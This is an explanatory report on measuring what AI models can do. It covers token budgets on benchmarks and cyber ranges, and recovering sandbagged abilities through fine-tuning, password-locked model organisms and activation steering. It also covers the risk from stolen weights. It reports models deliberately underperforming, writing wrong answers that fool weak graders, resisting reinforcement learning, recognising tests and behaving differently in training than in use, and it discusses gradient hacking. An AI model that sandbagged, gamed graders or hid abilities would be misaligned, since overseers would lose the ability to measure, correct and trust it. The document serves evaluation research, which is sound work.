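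McFadyen and colleagues drew each scaling curve by recording how many tokens each attempt had used when it first reached its best score. The curve plots the average score that attempts had earned within each token budget. The table compares the largest budget commonly used for each main benchmark with the study's cap.

| Benchmark | Common budget (tokens) | Cap in the study | Average gain in points | Attempts that ran out of tokens, without feedback |
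|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 5.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 34.5% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 7.9% |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.0% |

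TerminalBench's gain is small mainly because the cap was only slightly higher than the largest budget in common use. If scores kept rising at the same rate, a tenfold increase in budget would add about 9 points, close to the 12 for FrontierMath. The same calculation gives about 1 point for SWE-Bench Pro and 0.1 for HealthBench. The FrontierMath figure is also uncertain, because the study used only 12 of its problems and the gains varied widely between models.

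On the cyber tasks, the curves were still rising at 50 million tokens for all ten models tested. The companion post, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, reported that models solved about 8% of AISI's narrow cyber tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. No model used less than 30 million tokens to complete The Last Ones, a cyber range that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded only failures on that range, even from models that could complete it with a larger budget.

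AISI's time horizons changed even more. For the most capable recent models, the length of cyber task that a model completes 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when AISI raised the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did, so the trend in time horizons among models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper at the higher cap. A government that tracked only results at the lower cap would underestimate both what the models could do and how quickly they were improving.

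Many people could afford these budgets. At the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 for an average attempt and less than $60 for the most expensive, and falling token prices are making such attempts cheaper. Evaluations are costly because they test many tasks several times each. An attacker with one target doesn't have that expense, so they may afford more tokens per attempt than the evaluators could.

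### When a cap makes failure certain

AISI compared the length of a task for a skilled human with the fewest tokens that any tested agent had used to solve it. Across 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, the two followed a rough power law:

tokens needed = A × hᵅ,

where h is the human time in hours, A sets the scale, and the fitted exponent α was between about 0.7 and 1. With α = 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens. With α = 0.7, it needs about 1.6 times as many.

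AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. These rise faster than the fitted exponent implies, so it is safer to set the formula's scale from an actual result. If a 20-hour task needs at least 30 million tokens, as The Last Ones did, the formula gives the longest task an agent could finish under various token caps.

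| Token cap | Longest task in reach if α = 1 | Longest task in reach if α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 1 hour 40 minutes | 35 minutes |
| 10 million | 6 hours 40 minutes | 4 hours 10 minutes |
| 50 million | 33 hours | 41 hours |
| 100 million | 67 hours | 112 hours |

If α = 1, a task that would take a person 40 hours needs 60 million tokens, so every attempt under a cap of 50 million will fail, however good the model is. Evaluators could run 3,000 attempts and correctly conclude that the success rate under that cap is below 0.1%, but they would have learned nothing about the success rate under a cap of 60 million. If α = 0.7, the same task needs about 49 million tokens and just fits under the 50 million cap, though a single mistake that took many tokens to fix would still push an attempt over it.

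The example is only illustrative. AISI warns that individual tasks vary a lot around the trend and that human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty. More efficient models may also need fewer tokens. The fit has to leave out tasks that no agent has solved, including long tasks that need more tokens than any test has allowed, so it may underestimate how many tokens long tasks need.

A trend across many tasks doesn't show how performance on any one task changes with a larger budget. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) raises a similar problem with time horizons. Models succeed less often at longer tasks, and the shape of this decline has two possible explanations. An agent's risk of a fatal mistake may fall as it gets further into a task, as some researchers have concluded. Or each task may have its own constant risk, in which case agents fail the riskiest tasks early and only the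 safer ones remain. Only repeated runs of the same tasks can distinguish these explanations.

A smooth scaling curve can be misleading in the same way. It may average a hundred tasks, each of which the model fails below some budget and does easily above it. Evaluators who care about one particular attack need to run that attack at several budgets, because a benchmark's average curve doesn't show where the attack's threshold lies.

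### One long attempt or many short ones

METR staff had expected scores to level off on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended problems in machine-learning research. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs Use Adequate Labor*, a post on the joelbkr blog, they recall thinking that the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1-preview, were too clumsy to keep improving. The first results showed steady gains, with perhaps a hint of levelling off. They collected more data, and the gains remained steady.

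The horizontal axis of that graph was the number of attempts. A footnote in the post says that a single attempt on RE-Bench typically levels off over time, but the score keeps rising if a scaffold restarts the model many times and keeps the best result. This works because an agent can usually see its score on these tasks as it goes. An evaluator who used all their tokens on one long attempt would therefore have found a ceiling that does not appear when the same tokens are used for many short attempts.

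joelbkr lists other benchmarks where budgets were probably too small. One of them gives agents ten hours to improve a small language model, but several models stop after two to four hours on average, even though longer runs tend to score higher. Another compares agents that spend a few dollars per task with people whose work would cost hundreds. The post doesn't report what would happen with larger budgets, so these are reasons to suspect an elicitation gap rather than measurements of one.

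*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares long attempts with a baseline, the best of several independent attempts. It scores solutions by Elo rating, which ranks them by comparing them with one another. The baseline rating rises in proportion to the logarithm of the tokens used. After coding agents had summarised and replaced their history a few times, they improved no faster than this baseline, whereas expert human programmers improved faster. On a packing puzzle with a budget of 100 million tokens, three medium-length sessions beat one long session by 264 Elo points and ten short ones by 355.

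McFadyen and colleagues also tested different ways of dividing a fixed token budget. At the full cap, spreading the tokens over ten attempts instead of one raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath it rose only from 63% to 65%, and three of the newer models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. Ten attempts began to outperform one at around 220,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but only at 9 to 10 million on FrontierMath, where each attempt needs more tokens to make progress. So anyone who claims that a capability is infeasible with a budget of 10 million tokens should also state how the model may divide them.

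These results assume that someone can tell which attempt succeeded. In a review of ways to measure capability, METR cites research in which the share of problems solved by at least one sample kept growing as the number of samples rose ten-thousandfold. Common ways of choosing the correct sample stopped improving after several hundred samples when no automatic check could identify it. An attacker who can see whether a break-in worked has such a check, but someone with a list of untested ideas may have no way to tell which ones would work.

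### Cases in which more tokens hardly helped

HealthBench is the clearest exception in AISI's study. All six models had stopped improving by 16,000 tokens, and a cap 625 times higher added only 0.3 points. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the models may lack medical knowledge that further reasoning can't supply, that the scaffold may be poorly suited to the task, or that the grader model may have been unable to recognise further improvement.

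But other changes to the protocol raised HealthBench scores. An answer counted as a success if it scored above the overall median. Ten separate attempts succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 50% for a single attempt with the same total budget. Revising an answer within one attempt added 14 percentage points on the same measure. Models often reached a good answer and then submitted a worse one, and the study counted their best answer. So although scores plateau as attempts get longer with this scaffold, the models can score above that plateau.

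*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which reports a test by several governments, found less benefit from larger budgets on cyber tasks. Two unnamed models, E and F, attempted two sets of capture-the-flag tasks, Cybench and Intercode. Doubling model E's limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens barely changed its success rate on Cybench, which was about 10%, even though the model used up its tokens on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed. Both models got most of their successes within the first million tokens.

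The records of the attempts help to explain this. Model E issued exactly the same command at least three times in a row in 29% of its attempts. Seah and colleagues concluded that it was using its tokens unproductively and that the limit didn't cause its failures. That seems right for budgets up to 5 million tokens, but the exercise didn't include a budget of 50 million. Model F usually gave up long before it reached the limit, so a higher limit could hardly affect it. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, models that stopped early made further progress when the scaffold prompted them to continue, but nobody tried that with Model F.

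Better prompts and tools didn't help the two models much either. Asking them to reason step by step or showing them a worked example mostly lowered their scores. Removing one of their main tools lowered their success somewhat, but they often worked around this, for example by running command-line instructions from inside a Python program.

Other models have solved most of the Cybench tasks. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved 94% of them with a limit of $2.10 per attempt. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76% with a limit of $0.80 and 86% with a limit of $2.10. The two studies used different scaffolds, but the gap is so large that Models E and F were probably weaker.

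A larger budget barely helped DeepSeek v4 Flash when Kassianik and colleagues gave it the defensive task of investigating past intrusions by searching security records. Doubling the spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score from 73.0% to 73.9% and increased the number of tool calls by 11%. Stronger models came close to their best scores within about 20 tool calls. Kassianik and colleagues concluded that choosing the right searches mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Gains from using more tokens on attack tasks may therefore not carry over to other security tasks.

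In the same study, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 0% on Cybench because it refused all 117 attempts before using any tools, so no increase in budget would have raised its score. It scored 88% on the defensive tasks. A curve of its Cybench score against budget would be flat at zero, as it would be for a model with no ability.

AISI found that newer models did worse than the models they replaced on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. So a method that worked on an older model may fail on its successor, and evaluators can't assume that a new model has all the abilities of the last one.

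### Telling a real plateau from one made by the test

When a score stops rising, evaluators should check the scale of the graph before deciding whether the model or the test has reached its limit. On AISI's cyber tasks, each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of points. If that number were five, going from 1 million to 2 million tokens would add five points, and so would going from 25 million to 50 million, which takes 25 times as many extra tokens. On a linear scale, the curve would look almost flat over the second range, so evaluators should plot the budget logarithmically.

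They also need a rule for what counts as flat. McFadyen and colleagues call a curve flat if, between half the cap and the full cap, it rises by less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, or 0.3 points over that doubling. With 100 tasks and five attempts at each, two successes in the second half of the budget are enough to make the curve count as rising. FrontierMath had only 60 attempts per model and condition, so one was enough. If there were none, an attempt's chance of succeeding in that half could still be as high as about 5%, by the formula for zero successes, and higher after allowing for the similarity between attempts at the same problem.

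A higher token cap can help only attempts that would otherwise run out of tokens, so how the attempts ended is often more informative than the curve of scores against token caps. On HealthBench without feedback, every attempt ended because the model began repeating its answer, not because it ran out of tokens. The flat curve up to 10 million tokens is therefore very weak evidence about what the model would achieve if it kept doing new work for 10 million tokens. On TerminalBench, a third of the attempts did run out, so the cap was clearly limiting the score.

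The test environment can also create a plateau. In the joint exercise, a language model scanned the records of the Intercode attempts for problems that the agent didn't cause. It flagged failed internet access in almost all of the roughly 40 hard tasks, but in very few of the easy ones. Where it flagged missing applications, it usually flagged failed internet access too. If a task needs a program that the agent can't download, extra tokens only lead to more failed downloads. The scan can't show that access would have changed the results, but it is a reason to fix the environment and rerun the tasks before attributing the failures to the model.

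Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview both levelled off on The Last Ones, but Mythos Preview did so at a high score, while Sonnet 4.5 completed much less of the attack under nearly the same protocol. Neither an impossible task nor a broken environment can therefore explain where Sonnet 4.5 stopped. Its plateau is more likely to be a limit of the model, at least with that scaffold. HealthBench offers no such comparison, because all the models levelled off and a fault in the scaffold or the grading could have affected every one of them.

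Evaluators often save money by estimating low-budget results from high-budget attempts, counting how many had succeeded by 1 million tokens, by 2 million and so on. Both the joint exercise and AISI did this. METR points out that the shortcut is valid only if the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on the budget it expects. A person with a week to finish a project works differently from one with a day, and an agent that knows its limit may also adjust to it. METR recommends telling agents their token budget, though it is unclear how much difference this makes.

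Irregular suggests choosing a budget by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high for small budgets, which produce few successes, then falls as the budget grows, and rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget at the lowest point is a sensible guide to what an economical attacker would spend. It is a poor place to stop when seeking an upper bound on what the model can do, because models may solve the hardest tasks only with larger budgets. AISI is instead trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether a larger budget still lets models solve new tasks.

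### What published failures leave out

Readers can make these checks only if they know how a test was run, and published reports often omit this. McFadyen and colleagues collected 61 earlier sources that reported results on the benchmarks in their study. A token budget was missing from 69% of them, a time limit from 77% and a limit on turns from 93%. A low score from such a source could mean that the model was weak or that the test ended early.

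Academic papers also often test weak models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor) searched more than 112,000 records and identified 18,574 papers that evaluated language models. It compared each tested model with the best one publicly available at the time, using an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about 4 points a year. This result depends heavily on estimated test dates. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the gap was only 3.52 points.

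About half of the abstracts nevertheless drew conclusions about "AI" in general. Of the full papers on models with an optional reasoning mode, only 21% disclosed whether it was on. Small shortfalls in a test's set-up can add up. The audit gives the example of a test that gets 95% of the possible performance on each of nine independent aspects, such as tools, prompts and reasoning settings. That test measures only 63% of what the system can do, and the figure falls to 39% if it gets 90% on each. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that the aspects aren't independent, and that a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another.

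The audit doesn't show that any particular negative finding is wrong, since nobody reran the experiments. A better model with better tools might fail in the same way. But an abstract's claim that AI can't do something may rest on an experiment with an older model that had no tools and its reasoning mode switched off, which is too narrow a test to show that the task is infeasible.

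## Whether further training draws out what prompting does not

A model that refuses dangerous requests, or that sandbags, may keep failing however good its tools are. Fine-tuning can change that behaviour, so evaluators tend to treat a failure after fine-tuning as stronger evidence of inability than a failure after prompting.

The argument depends on how many examples the training needs. If a model can do a task but holds back, training only has to stop it from holding back. Redwood Research compares this sandbagging with refusal, which developers can train away with very few examples because "do not refuse" is a simple rule. A model that lacks the ability has to learn it from the examples, which should take many more. So if training on a modest number of good examples makes no difference, the model probably lacks the ability.

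Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, it fine-tuned the model as an attacker might, to find out whether this could push it past the danger thresholds in OpenAI's safety framework. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve what METR published.

### Releasing an ability or teaching it

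If a model's weights are public, it makes little difference whether training drew out an ability or taught it, since an attacker could run the same training. The difference matters if users can't train the model, because counting a taught ability would overstate what they could get from it. It also matters when fine-tuning fails. Failure after training on a few examples suggests that the model lacks the ability only if drawing out an ability is much easier than teaching one.

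In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that doesn't supply the capability itself. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate like a professional, but it couldn't include a French–English dictionary. Training examples can also supply the capability, because a few thousand translated words amount to a small dictionary.

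The type of training also doesn't establish whether a capability was drawn out or created. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates training that makes already accessible behaviour more likely from training that expands the range of behaviour the model can access. Training on good enough demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning may only amplify what it could already do.

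According to *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), neither accuracy, nor loss curves, nor the number of examples needed cleanly shows whether training released an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. A jump in the score after a handful of training examples suggests release, and a slow climb suggests teaching. But a few examples can teach a simple rule, and a deeply buried ability might take hundreds to release.

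That paper proposes measuring how much information the training puts into the weights. If a model gives an answer probability p, recording that answer with the model's help takes −log₂ p bits, so good predictions make for a short record. The measure adds up the bits for each example just before the model trains on it, then subtracts the bits that the finished model would need for the same examples:

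information absorbed = Σ −log₂ pᵢ₋₁(yᵢ) − Σ −log₂ pₙ(yᵢ),

where yᵢ is the answer to example i, pᵢ₋₁ is the probability from the model after i − 1 examples, and pₙ is the probability from the model after all n.

Suppose two models start by guessing among four options, a loss of 2 bits per answer, and both finish 99% sure of the right one. The first gets there after one example, so it absorbs about 2 bits over a hundred questions. The second improves gradually, with an average loss of 1 bit per question, and absorbs about 99 bits. The first probably had the ability already, but absorbing only 2 bits doesn't prove it, because a single missing fact can also take very few bits to learn.

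### Hiding an ability and looking for it

Kaur recommends a more direct check, a positive control. Greenblatt and colleagues made models for such a test by hiding known abilities behind a password. For their coding task, they trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to answer well when the prompt contained the password and to imitate a much weaker model, Pythia-1B, when it didn't. They then fine-tuned this locked model on other problems without the password and measured how much of the hidden performance returned, using its score with the password as the benchmark.

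They did the same for mathematics problems, for explaining mistakes in code, and for MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. Training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on the tasks with long answers, but MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full written answer carries more information than a single-letter answer and is harder to memorise. An evaluator who trained on four MMLU questions and saw little improvement would have been wrong to conclude that the model lacked the ability to answer correctly.

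Good demonstrations from one part of a subject also unlocked other parts. Training on one category or difficulty level of mathematics problems worked as well as training on all of them. In a model locked on both coding and mathematics, examples from one subject helped with the other, even when each subject had its own password.

Poor demonstrations were much less useful, and adding more of them didn't help. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a mediocre model, they outperformed Llama but often stayed far below their hidden ability. This weakens the conclusions Anthropic could draw from its 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, in which it fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

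Gains from training on poor demonstrations help show whether training released an existing ability or taught a new one. A model that outperforms its teacher can't have got the extra performance by copying. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained locked models on the same answers that the locking had taught them to imitate, and scores still rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Such gains are better evidence that the ability was already there than gains from expert demonstrations, which might have taught it.

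Evaluators who have no demonstrations can use reinforcement learning if they can recognise a correct answer. In one method in the study, the locked model produced 640 answers and was trained on the best 64, and this cycle was repeated 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance on coding and explaining mistakes. It did worse on mathematics, because the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which solved so few problems that there were few correct answers to reinforce. A model locked to produce random text never improved.

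Locks that developers add at the end of training might be unusually easy to undo. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with small models on a toy task, comparing locks added by fine-tuning with locks present from the start of training. Further training undid both kinds, but the locks present from the start took two to four times as much data.

### Weaker supervisors

A year later, Hofstätter and colleagues compared several elicitation methods in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). Some of their models were password-locked. Others also had circuit-breaking, a defence that trains the model's internal activity (the numbers it computes at each layer as it reads text), as well as its answers, to differ when the password is absent. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) summarise the findings in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*. Prompting and fine-tuning both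 recovered hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to the internal activity, failed on both. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning.

Their recommendation assumes that evaluators have good answers to train on. A 2026 study by Ryd and colleagues tested training with supervisors weaker than the model. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally...* describes the study as a contest between two teams. A red team trained gpt-oss-120b to give plausible but wrong answers when instructed to, which it did up to 90% of the time. A blue team then tried to recover the model's real performance on Olympiad mathematics, science questions and programming. The blue team had ten verified answers and two supervisors, the weak GPT-4o-mini and the very weak Llama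 3.1-8B. The red team knew the blue team's methods and could prepare the model for them.

| Training by the blue team | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Supervised, on the weak supervisor's answers | 85–94% |
| Supervised, on the very weak supervisor's answers | 40% on mathematics |
| Supervised, on ten verified answers | 83–99% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | almost none on mathematics |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 88–99% |

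With reinforcement learning alone, the model learned to write wrong answers that convinced the supervisor, which raised its reward without improving its accuracy. An evaluator who had only the supervisor's scores would have thought the training was succeeding. Supervised training first got the model to attempt correct answers, which reinforcement learning could then strengthen. The combination reached 88% or more even with the very weak supervisor.

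In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to resist reinforcement learning. The models did resist it, but supervised training on examples quickly recovered the suppressed abilities. Failing to elicit a capability with reinforcement learning alone is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks it, at least if supervised examples are available.

### Changing the model's internal activity

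Le and colleagues returned to steering and found that it can work if it sets a number instead of adding to one. They recorded the model's internal activity while it answered honestly and while it sandbagged, and took the difference between the averages as a direction, v. During the test they replaced the activity h with

h′ = h − (h·v)v + t v,

where v has length 1. The middle term removes whatever lies along the direction, and the last puts back t, the typical value when the model is honest. They call this reference-grafting, and they applied it at up to five places in the model without changing any weights.

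On eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, grafting recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap between the scores without and with the password. Fine-tuning recovered between 90% and 103%. A figure above 100% means that the model scored slightly higher than it did with the password. Edits in random directions recovered almost none of the gap.

Grafting inserts the same few numbers whatever the question, so it can hardly have taught the models the answers. A direction that Le and colleagues derived from primary-school science questions even elicited hidden answers about hazardous biology. This is much better evidence that an ability was present than a learning curve could provide.

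Eleven successes out of eleven imply a sensitivity of at least 76%, at 95% confidence, if the models are independent samples of the kind evaluators will meet. At 76% sensitivity, a test that fails to elicit the capability would lower the probability that it is present from 30% to about 9%. But the eleven models had the same kind of lock and came from only three families, so the real uncertainty is greater.

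How well grafting and fine-tuning recover a hidden capability depends heavily on the type of lock. When Le and colleagues added circuit-breaking to one of their smaller models, grafting left the score slightly lower than before, and fine-tuning recovered no more than 19% of the gap. With the password, the same model still scored within 4 points of its original level. Evaluators without the password would have seen two methods with excellent records fail and wrongly concluded that the model lacked the ability.

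The scoring can also overstate how much capability was recovered. Le and colleagues tested grafting on a circuit-broken model released by Hofstätter and colleagues. Grafting seemed to recover 89% of the gap when they looked only at which answer letter the model favoured. But the text the model wrote was largely incoherent, and counting only coherent answers lowered the figure to 35%.

*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) examines attention heads, the components that carry information between different parts of a text. It grouped heads whose activity varied together and found that, in all four models tested, the groups were less tightly connected when a prompt told the model to underperform. Switching off the heads that had lost the most connections raised Mistral-24B's MMLU score from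 24% to 53%, while switching off random heads left it at about 22%. Replacing the selected heads' output with small trained adjustments raised the score to 71%, compared with 68% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same four examples.

Niyigaba and colleagues also tried fine-tuning two of Hofstätter and colleagues' password-locked models. Accuracy after full fine-tuning averaged only 28% on one and 18% on the other, compared with 58% and 51% when the prompt included five correct examples. Le and colleagues had recovered nearly all the hidden performance of two such models by grafting, so the ability was probably present. The studies used different training recipes, and it isn't clear which difference matters. Still, the result contradicts the idea that failure after fine-tuning is always more informative than failure after prompting. Evaluators need to try both and keep the best score.

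### The premises behind trust in fine-tuning

Redwood Research breaks the case for fine-tuning into three premises, here in simplified form:

1. If the model would underperform on the test tasks, it also underperforms on the training tasks.
2. The training signal penalises underperformance.
3. When the signal penalises underperformance, training removes it.

Together, these premises imply that the model's score after training is close to the best it would do in use. The experiments support each premise only in some conditions.

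#### Training has to cover the behaviour

In Redwood Research's example, a developer has ten dangerous tasks, one of which is to cooperate secretly with another AI system, and randomly puts five in the training set and five in the test set. If the model sandbags only on that task, there is a 50% chance that the task is in the test set, in which case the training never includes the behaviour it is supposed to remove. A random split reliably includes such behaviour in training only when there are many more tasks than evaluators usually have.

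Training a model on the dangerous task is the obvious remedy when prompting fails, but it may teach the model the task. Redwood Research thinks that even GPT-2, a model from 2019, could probably learn to misbehave whenever a prompt contains a particular date. If a model passed such a test after being trained on it, that would be little evidence of what the model could do beforehand.

Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on examples from one locked subject unlocked other locked subjects, which is encouraging. But training on a subject they had not locked was not very effective.

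Models may also behave differently in training and in use because they can tell the two apart. Ryd and colleagues gave their sandbagging model clues about whether it was in training or in use. With the very weak supervisor, the share of performance recovered fell from 88% to 36% on mathematics and from 99% to 60% on science. In some runs, the model learned to answer correctly in training but continued sandbagging afterwards. The method therefore requires training and use to look the same to the model, including the format of the prompts.

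It is becoming harder to keep models from recognising when they are being tested. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's published description of Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, showed models getting better at recognising test scenarios and adjusting their behaviour. Jang and colleagues found that leading models sometimes reason explicitly about holding back during training when they have enough information about their situation. The models did this more often when they picked up the information from their surroundings than when their instructions stated it.

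A developer could avoid relying on coverage by showing that the model is unlikely to sandbag. Redwood Research suggests three kinds of evidence: the model can't think of sandbagging as a strategy, its scores follow the trend of earlier models, and it does better on easy problems than on hard ones, as honest models do. The first was plausible for the models Redwood had in mind, which it thought could barely reason this way, but Jang and colleagues' findings make it hard to assume for current models.

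The other two work best for familiar skills. If a model sandbagged on research in general, many engineers would be trying to improve its research, and if it sandbagged on only a few tasks, its scores on them would be conspicuously low. But Redwood Research admits that nobody knows how good a model should be at, for example, manipulating its internal activity to fool a monitor, so a low score there wouldn't look suspicious.

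#### The signal has to penalise underperformance

Supervised training penalises a poor answer only if the demonstrations are better than the model's current answers, and reinforcement learning does so only if the grader can tell poor answers from better ones. Neither condition holds if the model's real ability exceeds that of its supervisors. Training may then teach the model to imitate human limits or to exploit the grader's mistakes.

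This can happen even if the model isn't superhuman in general. In one of Redwood Research's examples, a model recognises the owner of an anonymous account by their writing style, which a human evaluator in a hurry is unlikely to manage. A model's best strategy may also be very different from a person's. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, AI agents check their score about eight times as often as human experts, so training them to work like the experts might make them perform worse. *An Empirical Study of Methods for SFTing Opaque Reasoning* adds that future models may reason in idiosyncratic English or without words, which would make it hard to write demonstrations of their reasoning.

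Supervisors can partly compensate by taking more time. Redwood Research points out that a person could take a week to prepare or judge an action that a model produces in five minutes. Ryd and colleagues' results suggest that supervision can work even when the supervisor is much weaker than the model. But their tasks were short and had known answers, which let the blue team start with ten verified examples and let the researchers measure how much it recovered. Both would be difficult for a skill that no person has.

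#### Training has to remove it

Even with a good training signal, fine-tuning may not change the model enough. Training reduces the average error, and deliberately failing one task in a thousand adds very little to that average. If success on that one task would be dangerous, even a small remaining error is unacceptable, and fine-tuning isn't precise enough to guarantee removing it.

Results can also vary widely between runs. Niyigaba and colleagues prompted Qwen3-32B to underperform, fine-tuned it on four examples in five runs, and then tested it on science questions. Accuracy averaged 77% with a standard deviation of 32 points. Four runs near 91% and one near 19% would produce those figures, and the model had scored about 18% before training. An evaluator who did only one run might have seen no improvement. With 16 examples, the average was 92% and the standard deviation only 1 point, so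 some failures of fine-tuning are easy to fix by repeating the training and adding examples.

Redwood Research also considers gradient hacking, in which a model interferes with its own training. In the version it quotes, the model arranges to fail badly if its goals change, which keeps training from changing them. Gradient hacking is speculative and would take advanced skills, and adding noise to the model or training only some of its parts might prevent it. Redwood Research is more worried about ordinary failures, such as having too few examples. Fine-tuning failed on the circuit-broken model in an ordinary way too, since the model did not plan to resist it.

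### Artificial hiding and unseen abilities

All of these controls use models that researchers trained or told to underperform. A model that came to sandbag by itself might do so differently, so the method's record on artificial cases might not carry over. Password-locked models have a simple rule for when to fail, and their hidden ability is unusually prominent because the researchers had just trained them in it. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge both differences and add that a model that sandbags without being trained or told to might never show the partial successes that reinforcement learning needs.

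Redwood Research expects fine-tuning to work largely regardless of why a model underperforms, since training on good answers should remove any simple habit of failing. If that theory is right, a few varied examples are enough to confirm it. The evidence from grafting is mixed. Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train some models to sandbag without a password, and grafting recovered 95% to 101% of the gap. When they repeated this with free-form text instead of a single answer letter, no edit that kept the text fluent worked on three of the four models. A direction taken from prompted sandbagging also recovered nothing from password-locked models. Grafting needs honest behaviour from the same kind of sandbagger, which evaluators may never see. Fine-tuning doesn't need this, so it may work better when the cause is unfamiliar, but the circuit-broken model shows that it doesn't work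 for every cause.

More varied model organisms could reduce this uncertainty, but not for abilities that nobody has seen. To build a positive control, researchers must first get a model to show the ability, so that they can hide it and know how much there is to recover. Redwood Research imagines a future model that can keep learning from experience for a month. Its developers might have trained it only to learn over days, with the longer ability emerging as a by-product that they don't know how to train directly. If the model withheld that ability, they would have no example to train on and no known score to aim for. They could measure how often fine-tuning recovers a password-locked skill in mathematics, but they would have to assume that the same rate applied to month-long learning.

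## The assumption that effort continues

The argument for delay assumes that people will keep trying to get a particular model to do a particular task. AI attracts a lot of effort, but most of it goes into new models, so a model that failed a test in spring may have nobody seriously working on it by winter.

### A red team as a stand-in for attackers

Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. Generalisation-bounding elicitation estimates what a model might do on its own if a situation in deployment triggers behaviour that testing missed. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most that people could get the model to do through prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning. The assumption that effort continues is about people's effort, so it applies to human-bounding elicitation.

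In human-bounding elicitation, a red team takes the place of the attackers the developer is worried about. If the red team uses method E_R with budget B_R, and the attackers could use method E_A with budget B_A, the red team's score is an upper bound on theirs only if

S(M, E_R, B_R) ≥ S(M, E_A, B_A).

Nobody can measure the right-hand side, so evaluators compare the two groups' labour and skills instead.

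Published research helps lone attackers and the red team equally only while the red team is still working. If a hobbyist releases a better scaffold during that time, both can use it, and the red team keeps its advantage in staff and skill. But if the team finished in April and the scaffold was published in December, an attacker in January can use it even though the team never could.

Britain's AISI is one of the largest real teams of this kind. It has roughly 100 employees and £360 million of government money, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, while its American counterpart will receive about $10 million this year. AISI is about as big as the red team of 100 contractors in Redwood Research's example, but it has to divide its staff among many models and dangers. A foreign intelligence service could put more people on one stolen model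 than AISI can, so AISI's failure to elicit a capability is better evidence that lone criminals would fail than that states would.

Elicitation depends on access as well as skill. In its cyber tests, AISI gives agents open internet access and switches off some safety filters, so AISI has more freedom than an ordinary customer. Someone who has stolen the weights has even more freedom, because they can remove every filter and fine-tune the model as much as they can afford.

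### Weights on a secure server and weights that have left it

A developer that keeps a model on its own secure servers can test it again whenever methods improve. Redwood Research suggests treating the model's use as a series of short periods, each with a fresh evaluation, during which the model and the methods around it stay roughly the same. A negative result then has to hold only until the next test. Outsiders also have to make their attempts on those servers, so the developer would have many chances to notice anyone who needed thousands of attempts to outdo the evaluators.

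Once weights are public or stolen, a negative result has to hold for as long as anyone might use the model. Suppose evaluators test a model with the best elicitation methods of the day and find nothing alarming. The developer guards the weights only lightly, and North Korea steals them. Two years later, better methods make the stolen model dangerous. The evaluators may have been right about every method that existed when they ran the test. But the developer used their result to decide how well to protect the weights, and it couldn't reverse that decision after the theft.

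Suppose a model scores 10 points below the danger threshold and better elicitation methods add 4 points a year. A developer that retests every six months needs a margin of only 2 points to be safe until the next test. But a stolen copy crosses the threshold after two and a half years, whether or not anyone is still testing it.

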